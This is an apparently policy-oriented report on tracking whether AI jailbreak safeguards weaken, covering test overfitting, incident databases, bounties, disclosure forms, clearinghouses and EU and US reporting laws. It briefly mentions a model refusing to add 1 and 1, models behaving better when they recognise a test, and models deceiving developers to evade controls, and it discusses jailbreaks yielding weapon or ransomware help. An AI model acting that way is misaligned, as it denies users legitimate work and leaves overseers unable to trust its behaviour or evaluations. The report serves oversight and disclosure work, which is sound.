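Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. They may be robust, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or they may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, as GPT-3.5 did in November 2023 when it refused to add 1 and 1.

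The gap between the rate of unsafe answers under attack and the rate on plain requests can shrink while a product gets worse. If unsafe answers to plain requests rose from 5% to 12%, and unsafe answers under attack rose from 15% to 18%, the gap would fall from 10 points to 6. Anyone who uses the gap to monitor a product over time should publish both rates.

Version 1.0 also covers only single text messages and excludes closed commercial products. Its judges tended to flag safe answers as unsafe, and their error rate was still above MLCommons' target. Maple and colleagues therefore couldn't give reliable margins of error for each model's results by category, so they did not publish those results, which a monitoring programme would need.

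### When developers learn the test

A developer that knows the test prompts can train its model or classifier to refuse them without making the product much safer. This is called overfitting, and it can happen without any intent to cheat. If a company retrains its classifiers on successful jailbreaks found in its logs, the monitors' own prompts will be among them. Results on the fixed set of test prompts would then improve steadily, partly because the monitors keep sending the same prompts.

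MLCommons keeps its attacks secret for this reason. It chose open-weight models partly to control who kept the prompts. But the plain requests in version 1.0 came from a public practice set, and Maple and colleagues plan to switch to a private one. People who monitor a commercial chatbot have less control, because every test sends their prompts to the company.

Testers can measure how much a safeguard has been overfitted to their prompts. Before the first round, they write twice as many prompts as they need, divide them at random and keep one half sealed. Suppose that after a year the success rate of the half in use has fallen from 4% to 1%, while the sealed half, sent for the first time, succeeds 3.5% of the time. Most of the apparent improvement would then come from overfitting. The sealed half can be used for this comparison only once, because the company will then have seen it.

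Another option is to replace a fifth of the prompts in each round. The prompts that stay the same allow comparison with the previous round, and the new ones show how the product handles prompts its developer hasn't seen. Abraham and Bucknall expect that private or rotating tests would reduce overfitting but not eliminate it. A model might also recognise that a prompt is a test and behave better than usual. Kaplan found no sign that this had affected his results, but he could not rule it out.

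## Who reports safeguard failures, and where are the reports recorded?

Users, journalists, independent researchers and AI companies all report safeguard failures, but no single place collects their reports. Public databases mainly record events that hurt somebody. Companies receive more detailed reports of jailbreaks and keep most of them confidential. All of this reporting is voluntary, except for the reports that some laws now require.

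Judging whether a safeguard has weakened requires at least four details from each report: the product version, the attack, the date it worked and the date of any fix. If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak in March, the developer fixes it in April, a reworded version works in May, and nobody gets hurt, the public databases will probably not mention either jailbreak. The developer may have all four details for both, but the researcher may have signed an agreement not to publish them.

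### Databases of harm

The AI Incident Database publicly records events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Journalists, researchers and ordinary users submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide which to accept. By 2024 it held more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 supporting reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Each incident is the editors' own account of an event, and the reports are the evidence for it, so ten articles about one event usually add ten reports but only one incident.

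For each incident, the editors record who developed the system, who deployed it, who was harmed or nearly harmed, and which systems were involved. They can name a product or platform instead of a model, so an entry can be complete without a model version. An editor interviewed by the AI Incident Database said it can take a lot of research just to find the first date of harm and the system's developer.

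A jailbreak that hurt nobody fits poorly into an incident database. According to the AI Incident Database's history of the project, the first dataset excluded hypothetical or academic results and those that had caused no real harm. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, audited 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and they list the database among those that now accept vulnerabilities too. But its entries still come mostly from the news, which rarely covers successful red-teaming sessions. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, add that technical flaws may get no timely coverage because the company quietly fixes them or the attacker is never detected.

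According to the AI Incident Database, its editors also accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. They might accept an event that they rejected the year before.

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an incident. The monitor relies mainly on news coverage, so it has much the same blind spot. The OECD has also written a standard framework for incident reports. The framework covers 21 of the 29 kinds of information that Longpre and colleagues looked for, more than any other system in their audit. Some countries, including the Netherlands, use it to share information internally, but the OECD had not turned it into a form that the public could submit.

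The databases also define "incident" differently. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that conflicting definitions make research based on different databases hard to compare.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has a form better suited to studying jailbreaks. It focuses on deliberate attacks against AI systems and accepts reports about any company's products. It is also the longest form in the audit, with 53 fields, 15 of them required. MITRE shares reports with other organisations, but its process includes no way to publish them, and people can't report anonymously.

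### What companies publish and what they keep

Some developers periodically publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. One example is Anthropic's 2025 report on a hacking group it calls GTG-1002. The developer investigates the case, decides whether to publish it and checks its own report. These reports are valuable because the developer can draw on full conversations and account records that nobody outside the company has.

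A company can report only the misuse it detects. If attackers find a jailbreak that also gets past its monitoring, its next report will not include their misuse. If a report has twice as many cases as the last one, the cause could be more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish. Piao and colleagues call OpenAI's misuse reports "a step in the right direction" and want companies to share data that outside researchers can study.

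Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, produce more evidence about jailbreaks that haven't yet hurt anyone. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement before submitting. The developer then decides whether the submission qualifies and how serious it is.

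The developer probably learns the version, the attack and the date from each valid submission, because it has to reproduce the jailbreak. It also knows when it made a fix, but outsiders learn almost none of this. Some bounties run for only a month or two and cover one product, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak at another time may have nowhere to send it.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 has much looser terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA and can also report it to other affected companies. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. They receive no payment.

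Companies can also share reports with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged an agreement for sharing such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it.

The table shows what an outsider can learn from each source. "Varies" means the detail is available only if a news article or the company happens to include it. "Confidential" means outsiders can't see the detail, whether or not the organisation records it.

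| Source | Product version | Attack | Date | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Varies | Varies | First harm | Varies |
| OECD monitor | Varies | Varies | News coverage | Varies |
| MITRE's incident sharing | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
| Developers' misuse reports | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Bounties with an NDA | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
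| Anthropic's cyber programme | If the finder publishes | If the finder publishes | If the finder publishes | If the finder publishes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |

The only detail outsiders can reliably find about a safeguard failure is a date, and it is usually not the date the safeguard failed. The first harm may come months after the failure, and news coverage even later.

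### Twelve reporting forms compared

Longpre and colleagues examined the 12 systems between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic opened its cyber programme. These are some of the forms they compared, with their own in the last row:

| Form | Products covered | Fields (required) | Anonymous reports | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws | OpenAI's | 7 (4) | No | Yes |
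| OpenAI, harmful content | OpenAI's | 12–15 (6–9) | No | No |
| Anthropic, security flaws | Anthropic's | 9–20 (5) | Yes | Yes |
| Google, AI flaws | Google's | 10–12 (8–9) | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 19 (7) | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | 23–29 (13) | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE | Any | 53 (15) | No | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 17–30 (6) | Yes | No |

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. OpenAI and Anthropic have forms for reporting security flaws that are separate from their jailbreak bounties, so those forms can offer a route to publication when the bounties don't.

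Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. A user might access Claude through Anthropic's website, the API or another company's product, with extended reasoning on or off. Most of the reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

A better form would not solve this by itself because, as Abraham and Bucknall found, companies don't disclose which dated version their chatbots use. Somebody who found a jailbreak could report the product's name and the date, but only the company could work out the version from its logs. After the company fixed the flaw, outsiders could not reproduce it.

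The audit's own checklist of 29 kinds of information includes the date of the problem and any steps taken to reduce the risk, but not the date a fix took effect. A form could therefore cover the whole checklist and still not show how long a jailbreak lasted.

### One form for every developer

Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and a researcher who wants to warn all of them has to fill in a different form for each. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more. They say this discourages reporting and leaves systems exposed.

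FLARE-AI is an open-source website that turns one submission into a report for every organisation that needs it. The team behind it consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The two largest groups were 14 academic researchers and nine people from AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most of the organisations were in North America or Europe.

The experts disagreed about how long the reporting form should be. People who find flaws wanted a short form and warned that a long one would discourage reporters, while the organisations that receive reports wanted more detail. FLARE-AI requires only six fields and offers up to 30, most of which appear only when relevant.

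The form starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the user answers yes to the last question, the form stops the report and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the user describes the system and the flaw, and can add steps for reproducing it, evidence files and plans for publication. At the end, the user can download the report, choose who should receive it, or both.

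Reports can still be too vague about the model version. An example report in Longpre and colleagues' paper lists the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo". That name covered several dated versions, including ones from before and after OpenAI's 2023 fix for popular jailbreaks, so a report that gave only this name would be of little use for tracking a safeguard.

FLARE-AI can send a report to CERT/CC, among other places. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how CERT/CC handles it. The report arrives in VINCE, the platform CERT/CC already uses for software flaws. Specialists there review it and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a public identification number and publish a note about it. This process is called coordinated disclosure, in which the product's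 makers learn of the flaw first and have an agreed time to repair it before the public is told.

The team released FLARE-AI as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. It delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and for the others it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. Longpre and colleagues asked security researchers to test early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. The team then fixed the problems the researchers ran into, but has not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

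FLARE-AI also doesn't keep the reports. Longpre and colleagues chose this partly to leave reporters in control and partly because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. So even if thousands of people used FLARE-AI, it would not become a record of how safeguards change. The reports would be scattered among the recipients, each with its own rules about what to publish.

### What AI companies agree to receive

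In a study published at the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, Piao and colleagues checked whether 264 AI companies, drawn from product lists compiled by the research firm Gartner, had a published way to report a security flaw. Of these, 96 companies (36%) had none, and another 21 (8%) gave only an email address or similar contact. About 16% had a policy for receiving reports but did not pay for them, and 40% ran a bounty programme.

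Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The share was higher among companies that make their own models, at about half. The table shows how often policies explicitly included or excluded some common problems:

| Problem | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the company's model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
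| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies clearly accept reports of flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own intellectual property much more readily than reports that a user can get a harmful answer. Harmful answers are the failure that matters most for safeguards against weapons or cybercrime.

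Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" companies explain how to report AI flaws, though eight of them offer only an unpaid channel outside the main programme. Another 115 are "silent" and 103 are "restrictive". "Restrictive" can mislead, because only seven of those companies explicitly refuse reports about AI, while the other 96 have no channel for any kind of flaw. Silent companies don't always refuse reports either. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has repaired some AI flaws even though its policy doesn't mention them.

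Companies usually give practical reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight said the flaws had no demonstrable security impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said outsiders could not reproduce the problem reliably. Google says a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

Google's point about sessions doesn't work for a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon, because the victims would be people who never used the product. The point does make sense for ordinary security, which aims to protect one customer from another.

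### The argument over secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have three main complaints about the present system, starting with the lack of channels for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

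One unanswered email doesn't prove that a company ignores every report it receives, but Shen and colleagues had a similar experience in 2023. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may be one reason companies don't reply, because a company that records a danger and then fails to fix it gives future plaintiffs evidence of negligence. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular case.

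They also object to the confidentiality terms. Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Such terms may prevent a researcher from warning a competitor whose model is vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

Finally, they argue that companies shouldn't be the only judges of reports about their own products. Each company uses its own standards, often unpublished, and has an incentive to call a finding minor because a successful universal jailbreak is bad publicity. Companies don't always act on this incentive. For example, OpenAI published the AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its own system cards. But if a company underrated submissions to its bounty program, outsiders would have no way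 to find out.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave stand to benefit from more open and better-paid reporting channels, since both look for jailbreaks as part of their work and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. They also slightly overstate the lack of alternatives, because CERT/CC and Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty platform for AI flaws, take reports about any company's products. Still, anyone can check the companies' published terms, and the study by Piao and colleagues independently supports the complaint about missing channels.

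Google says it relies on reporting tools inside its products because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two such tools, a thumbs-down button with a few labels and a form for unlawful content that promised no action. Neither had a place to describe how a jailbreak worked. They also dispute Google's claim about fixing jailbreaks, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

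The 2023 fix to GPT-3.5 partly supports both sides. It stopped most known jailbreaks within months, but some worked again when reworded. Even if Google is right that a full solution will take years, it would benefit from learning which attacks work now.

A stronger reason for companies to want confidentiality is that criminals could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that this danger is serious. They would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers straight away.

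Jailbreaks may need more secrecy than ordinary software flaws, even after a fix. A software patch usually removes the flaw, so publishing it later mainly endangers people who haven't installed the patch. Publishing a blocked jailbreak can still help attackers, because a reworded version may work.

This is a reason to keep the prompt secret, perhaps indefinitely. It is a much weaker reason to hide the product version, the general type of attack, the hours it took to find, and the dates when it worked and stopped working. Those details would show whether safeguards are weakening, and an attacker could do little with them once the jailbreak was fixed.

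Too much secrecy can also backfire. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's argument that without legitimate reporting channels that pay well, someone who finds a jailbreak may sell it on the black market. Others may refuse to sign an NDA and publish the jailbreak on social media, where attackers will see it as soon as the developer does.

### Proposals for a clearinghouse

A clearinghouse would be an independent organisation that receives reports about every company's models and passes them on. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would send standard reports to everyone affected. The paper also recommended that developers protect responsible researchers and pay for reports of flaws.

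Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the organisation to check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, grade each jailbreak against a standard that all the leading developers helped write, and notify the affected companies and governments at the same time. The companies would then have a limited time to make repairs. After that, the organisation would pay the finder from a fund supported by the developers and help the finder publish.

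It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how serious they were and how long they took to fix. No current source regularly publishes these figures. Tracking change would also require the product version and the effort spent finding each jailbreak, because a well-funded bounty can attract more reports even if no safeguard has weakened.

The US government already has a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, for flaws that AI models have discovered in ordinary software, but it does not handle flaws in the models' own safeguards (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). Gold Eagle publishes its findings through VINCE, the same platform that receives reports from FLARE-AI, so some of the infrastructure for a jailbreak clearinghouse exists. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*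 thought the government's promises were overblown but expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide which flaws to repair first.

A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would face further problems. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* reports that specialists expect FLARE-AI to struggle with irrelevant reports and to need the backing of bodies with enough authority to validate cases. Security researchers also warned Longpre and colleagues that people could flood a clearinghouse with the same jailbreak in slightly different words. Staff would have to decide which of these count as one jailbreak, which would affect every statistic they published. The El Destape article also mentions a US bill under which NIST would write standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database.

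The clearinghouse would also have to protect its database, because a collection of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be very valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. It could reduce the risk by deleting each prompt after the repair and keeping only the model version, dates and severity, but then nobody could retest the old jailbreak on a later version.

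## When must a company report a safeguard failure to a government?

A company usually has to report a safeguard failure to a government only after the failure has done serious harm. In the European Union, one death or one serious cyberattack can be enough. In California, and from 1 January 2027 in New York, misuse of a model normally has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, before the developer must report it. None of these laws requires a company to file an incident report merely because its safeguards have become easier to break.

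These are the main rules as of December 2026:

| | EU | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| What triggers a report | A "serious incident" | A "critical safety incident" | A "critical safety incident" |
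| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What becomes public | The code requires no publication of incident reports | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

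For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million.

### The European duty

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies to companies whose models are among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm. These companies must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

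The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) sets deadlines that specify what "undue delay" means. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

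The Code is voluntary, as CSET points out, so a company can show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Companies that sign the Code promise a first report giving the dates, the harm, the model and the chain of events. Later reports add the inputs that led to the harm and "any failures or circumventions" of safeguards. The company sends updates at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

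Companies have had less help with borderline cases. The Commission also drafted guidance on what counts as a serious incident, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the draft covers only "high-risk" AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty, and does not cover Article 55.

The public may learn more from independent testers than from incident reports. Companies that follow the Code must give some outside evaluators free access to their models, and normally can't hold back those evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. These terms are much looser than the bounty agreements that forbid researchers to discuss even repaired jailbreaks. However, a company can insist on a longer delay if publication would materially increase the risk, and it could easily make that argument about a working universal jailbreak.

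### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.
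- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.

Most harmful uses of a jailbreak could only fall under the last of these, which is narrowly defined. The model must have contributed materially to the 50 casualties or the $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, with "no meaningful human oversight", carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder.

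Only the deception trigger requires no actual harm, and it covers a model deceiving its developer, not a user tricking a model. SB 53 also requires a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This rule doesn't cover a dangerous jailbreak that nobody has used yet, because that isn't a critical safety incident.

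The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final version of the state's RAISE Act, uses the same definitions and emergency rule. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the act, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of deciding that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025) lists this deadline among the most contentious points in the negotiations.

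In both states, the duty to report covers every developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold. The fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including that of affiliated companies. A smaller developer that failed to report would break the law but face no fine under either act.

Even a complete set of reports might not show whether a safeguard had weakened. Both acts require the reporting form to cover the date of the event, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, but not the product version, the attack or the date of a fix.

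### Three invented events

Suppose that in March a researcher finds a universal jailbreak for a chatbot's biological safeguards and tells the developer, and nobody gets hurt. In June a criminal uses another jailbreak to write ransomware, then directs an attack that costs a shipping company $300 million. In September the developer's monthly tests show that the success rate of a fixed set of attacks has risen from 2% to 4%.

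| Event | Incident report in the EU, under the Code? | Incident report in California or New York? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak, no harm | No, though the company may have to update another report | No |
| Ransomware attack, $300 million damage | Yes, within five days | No |
| Success rate doubles | No, though the company may have to update another report | No |

The ransomware attack falls well short of the $1 billion threshold in the two states. Even if the attack had cost $2 billion, the developer might not have to report it, because a criminal was directing it. The same damage would count if the criminal had left the model to choose targets and break into them by itself. A lawyer might argue that damage from the human-directed attack should count too, because any jailbroken model has evaded its developer's control. That reading seems strained, since a jailbroken model is doing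 what its user asks.

If a jailbroken model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon that killed 60 people, the developer would have to report it, no matter how closely a person had supervised the model. The developer would not have to report it if the information was already publicly available in much the same form.

### Where gradual weakening might count

The Code comes closest to covering gradual weakening. It requires companies to reassess their overall safety framework if they have reasonable grounds to think it is no longer adequate, for example because safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". That describes the September test results fairly well. However, the company does this assessment itself. It must send the AI Office any update to the framework, but the Code doesn't expressly require it to send the assessment.

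A company may also have to report a safeguard failure through its Model Report, which it gives the AI Office before releasing a model. In it, the company explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The company must update the report if something has "materially undermined" the explanation.

Whether the September results would require an update therefore depends on what the company wrote before launch. If it argued that the risk was acceptable because attacks succeeded only 2% of the time, a rise to 4% seriously weakens that argument. If it had allowed for a 10% success rate, it could reasonably say that nothing had changed. The Code doesn't define "materially", so the company makes the first judgement.

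The March jailbreak might also require an update, because the Code's possible reasons for one include "near misses", which it defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Whether a universal jailbreak for biological weapons counts as a near miss depends on whether it is enough that a terrorist could have found it, or whether somebody must have actually tried to do harm.

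These updates can be slow. The company has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete one and then five business days to share it. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, but it can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and permitted uses haven't changed. Attackers could learn to break a safeguard much more easily without any of those changing, so the six-monthly update would not be triggered. The general duty to update would still apply if the company's explanation no longer held.

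California and New York laws cover gradual weakening of safeguards only indirectly. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so one that had promised to act on worsening test results could be fined for doing nothing. They also can't make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that knew attackers' success rate had doubled would risk breaking the law if it claimed its safeguards were as strong as ever.

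California also protects employees who assess these risks if they tell the state's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger. They can do this before anyone is hurt, but they need reasonable cause to believe the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. A rise from 2% to 4% probably wouldn't be enough by itself.

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. If the auditors looked at test results over time, they might uncover a weakened safeguard before it led to harm.

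### Voluntary reports in the United States

Anthropic has promised to go further than the state laws require. It says it will quickly investigate any significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse it finds and notify the appropriate parts of the US government. It also says it will share the safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them, and show officials its misuse reports before publishing them.

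Under this promise, the government should hear about the March jailbreak and probably the June attack. It is less clear whether the promise covers the September results, because a change in test scores is neither a new jailbreak nor a pattern of misuse. The promise has no deadline, and Anthropic decides what is significant. Anthropic made the promise when the government lifted export controls on Claude Fable 5, which the government had imposed after learning of a jailbreak. That jailbreak had caused no known harm, so neither state's law would have required a report.

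Anthropic also says it will take part in a federal clearinghouse set up under section 2(d) of an executive order of 2 June 2026. The clearinghouse appears to be Gold Eagle, which doesn't handle jailbreaks. Anthropic could use it to report a web browser vulnerability that Claude found, but would need another channel to tell the government how someone had tricked Claude into exploiting that vulnerability.

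### What the filings will show

California's Office of Emergency Services must produce its first summary of incident reports from 1 January 2027, and New York's office must do the same a year later. Both summaries will be anonymous and combine reports from different companies. The individual reports are exempt from the states' public-records laws. The Code sets no schedule for publishing figures.

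A California summary would not help much in judging whether jailbreaking had become easier. A summary that listed no incidents would be very weak evidence that safeguards had held, because none of the three hypothetical events would appear in it. If a summary listed an incident, either something terrible had happened or one of the rarer triggers had applied, such as a model deceiving its developer.

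### Should the duties be wider?

The main argument for wider reporting duties is that reports of harm come too late. Turning a jailbreak into an attack can take months, and a government that learned of the jailbreak at the start could use that time to test other companies' models or warn likely targets. According to SB 53's preamble, timely reporting should keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", yet the law mostly requires reports only after a disaster.

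Governments could also compare reports from different companies. If the attack success rate against one developer's safeguards doubles, the developer can't easily tell whether its own update caused the rise or attackers in general have learned new techniques. If four companies reported similar rises in the same month, new techniques would be the more likely explanation.

The most practical objection to mandatory reporting is that it would produce too many reports. Franco's automated test alone produced 393 confirmed successes against Claude Fable 5, nearly all of them presumably too narrow to interest a government. A law could require reports only for universal jailbreaks, but companies define these differently, so the law would need its own threshold. The Code reduces the burden slightly by letting companies combine similar incidents in one report.

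Companies also worry about legal exposure, and the Commission has tried to reassure them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. New York's act lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as an effort to soften the threat of liability. SB 53 has no similar provision. Even if a report is exempt from public-records requests, a plaintiff may still be able to seek the same facts in court.

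A duty to report test results could also discourage testing, because a company that doesn't run tests has no results to report. Any such law would therefore have to require the tests and specify them closely enough that companies couldn't choose ones they were sure to pass.

Leaks are the most serious concern, as they would be for a jailbreak clearinghouse. SB 53 lets officials share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and every copy makes a leak more likely. The Code's later reports are especially sensitive because they include the inputs that led to the harm, which could include the jailbreak itself.

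Governments could get most of the benefit of wider reporting duties without companies sharing the jailbreaks. A government could collect less sensitive details, such as versions, dates and success rates, and ask for the prompt only when it had a reason to test it. California's largest developers already send the state a summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A similar summary for public products, with test results but no prompts, would cover the September event at little extra risk. New York might be able to require one without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets its new office consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency.

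## How can a report be checked for reliability and motive?

Suppose someone posts a screenshot in which a leading chatbot appears to explain how to make a nerve agent. The poster may have found a universal jailbreak, succeeded once by chance, received an answer with the chemistry wrong, or faked the text. Readers can't tell which from the screenshot alone. They should check the evidence first and then ask what the poster had to gain, because a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false.

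Most reports are difficult to check. Shayne Longpre, quoted in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), says people either email a flaw privately to the developer, where it disappears, or publicise it on social media. In 2025, Longpre, Ruth Appel and 32 co-authors proposed a standard form called the AI Flaw Report. According to Stanford CRFM, it has fields for the system, the times, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, which policies it violates, and tags that help the developer decide what to fix first. For flaws in a model's answers, the report should also state how often the bad answer appears. A completed form provides much of the information needed for the seven checks below, but someone still has to carry them out.

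### Who saw what, and when

The first check is the reporter's identity. A named person or organisation has a reputation to lose, and others can look up its record and ask it questions. A pseudonym used for years can serve the same purpose. Longpre and his co-authors also want developers to accept anonymous reports, which protects people who fear a lawsuit or a ban, but readers can judge an anonymous report only by its evidence.

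The next details to check are the product version, date, settings and type of access, which a monitoring programme would also record. Without them, a failed attempt to repeat the jailbreak is hard to interpret, because the developer may have fixed it in the meantime.

The third check is whether the records are complete. A full record starts with the first message and includes any standing instructions, uploaded files and results from software tools. A cropped screenshot could hide that the user supplied the dangerous information and asked the model to repeat it. The record should also include the failures and the complete answers, because jailbroken models can make things up. A reporter can publish a redacted version and give the full one to someone both sides trust.

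### What a signature proves

The fourth check is whether anyone has altered the records. A reporter can make changes detectable by signing the records digitally, using a secret key that has a matching public key. Software reduces the records to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and uses the secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the records, and the check fails if even one character has changed since the reporter signed them.

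A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed this exact file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the contents are true, since someone could invent a conversation in a text editor and sign it. It also doesn't show whether the file is complete, who used the key, or when. Showing the date requires a timestamp from a service that readers trust.

If the AI company's server digitally signed each answer, along with the conversation, the time and the model version, a user could prove that the company's system had produced it. Some chatbots offer a weaker substitute, a link to a copy of the conversation on the company's website. The user can't easily edit that copy, but it may leave out custom instructions.

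Some computer chips can sign a statement that identifies the software they are running. A company could use this technique, called cryptographic attestation, to show that an answer came from a particular model behind a particular set of safeguards. Abraham and Bucknall found that no company they checked lets users confirm this. But an attested answer could still be the only success in a thousand attempts, and its chemistry could be wrong.

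### Repetition, reproduction and comparison

The fifth check is repetition. A single screenshot is almost no help in telling how often an attack works, because a patient person can get one from an attack that works 1% of the time as well as from one that works 90% of the time.

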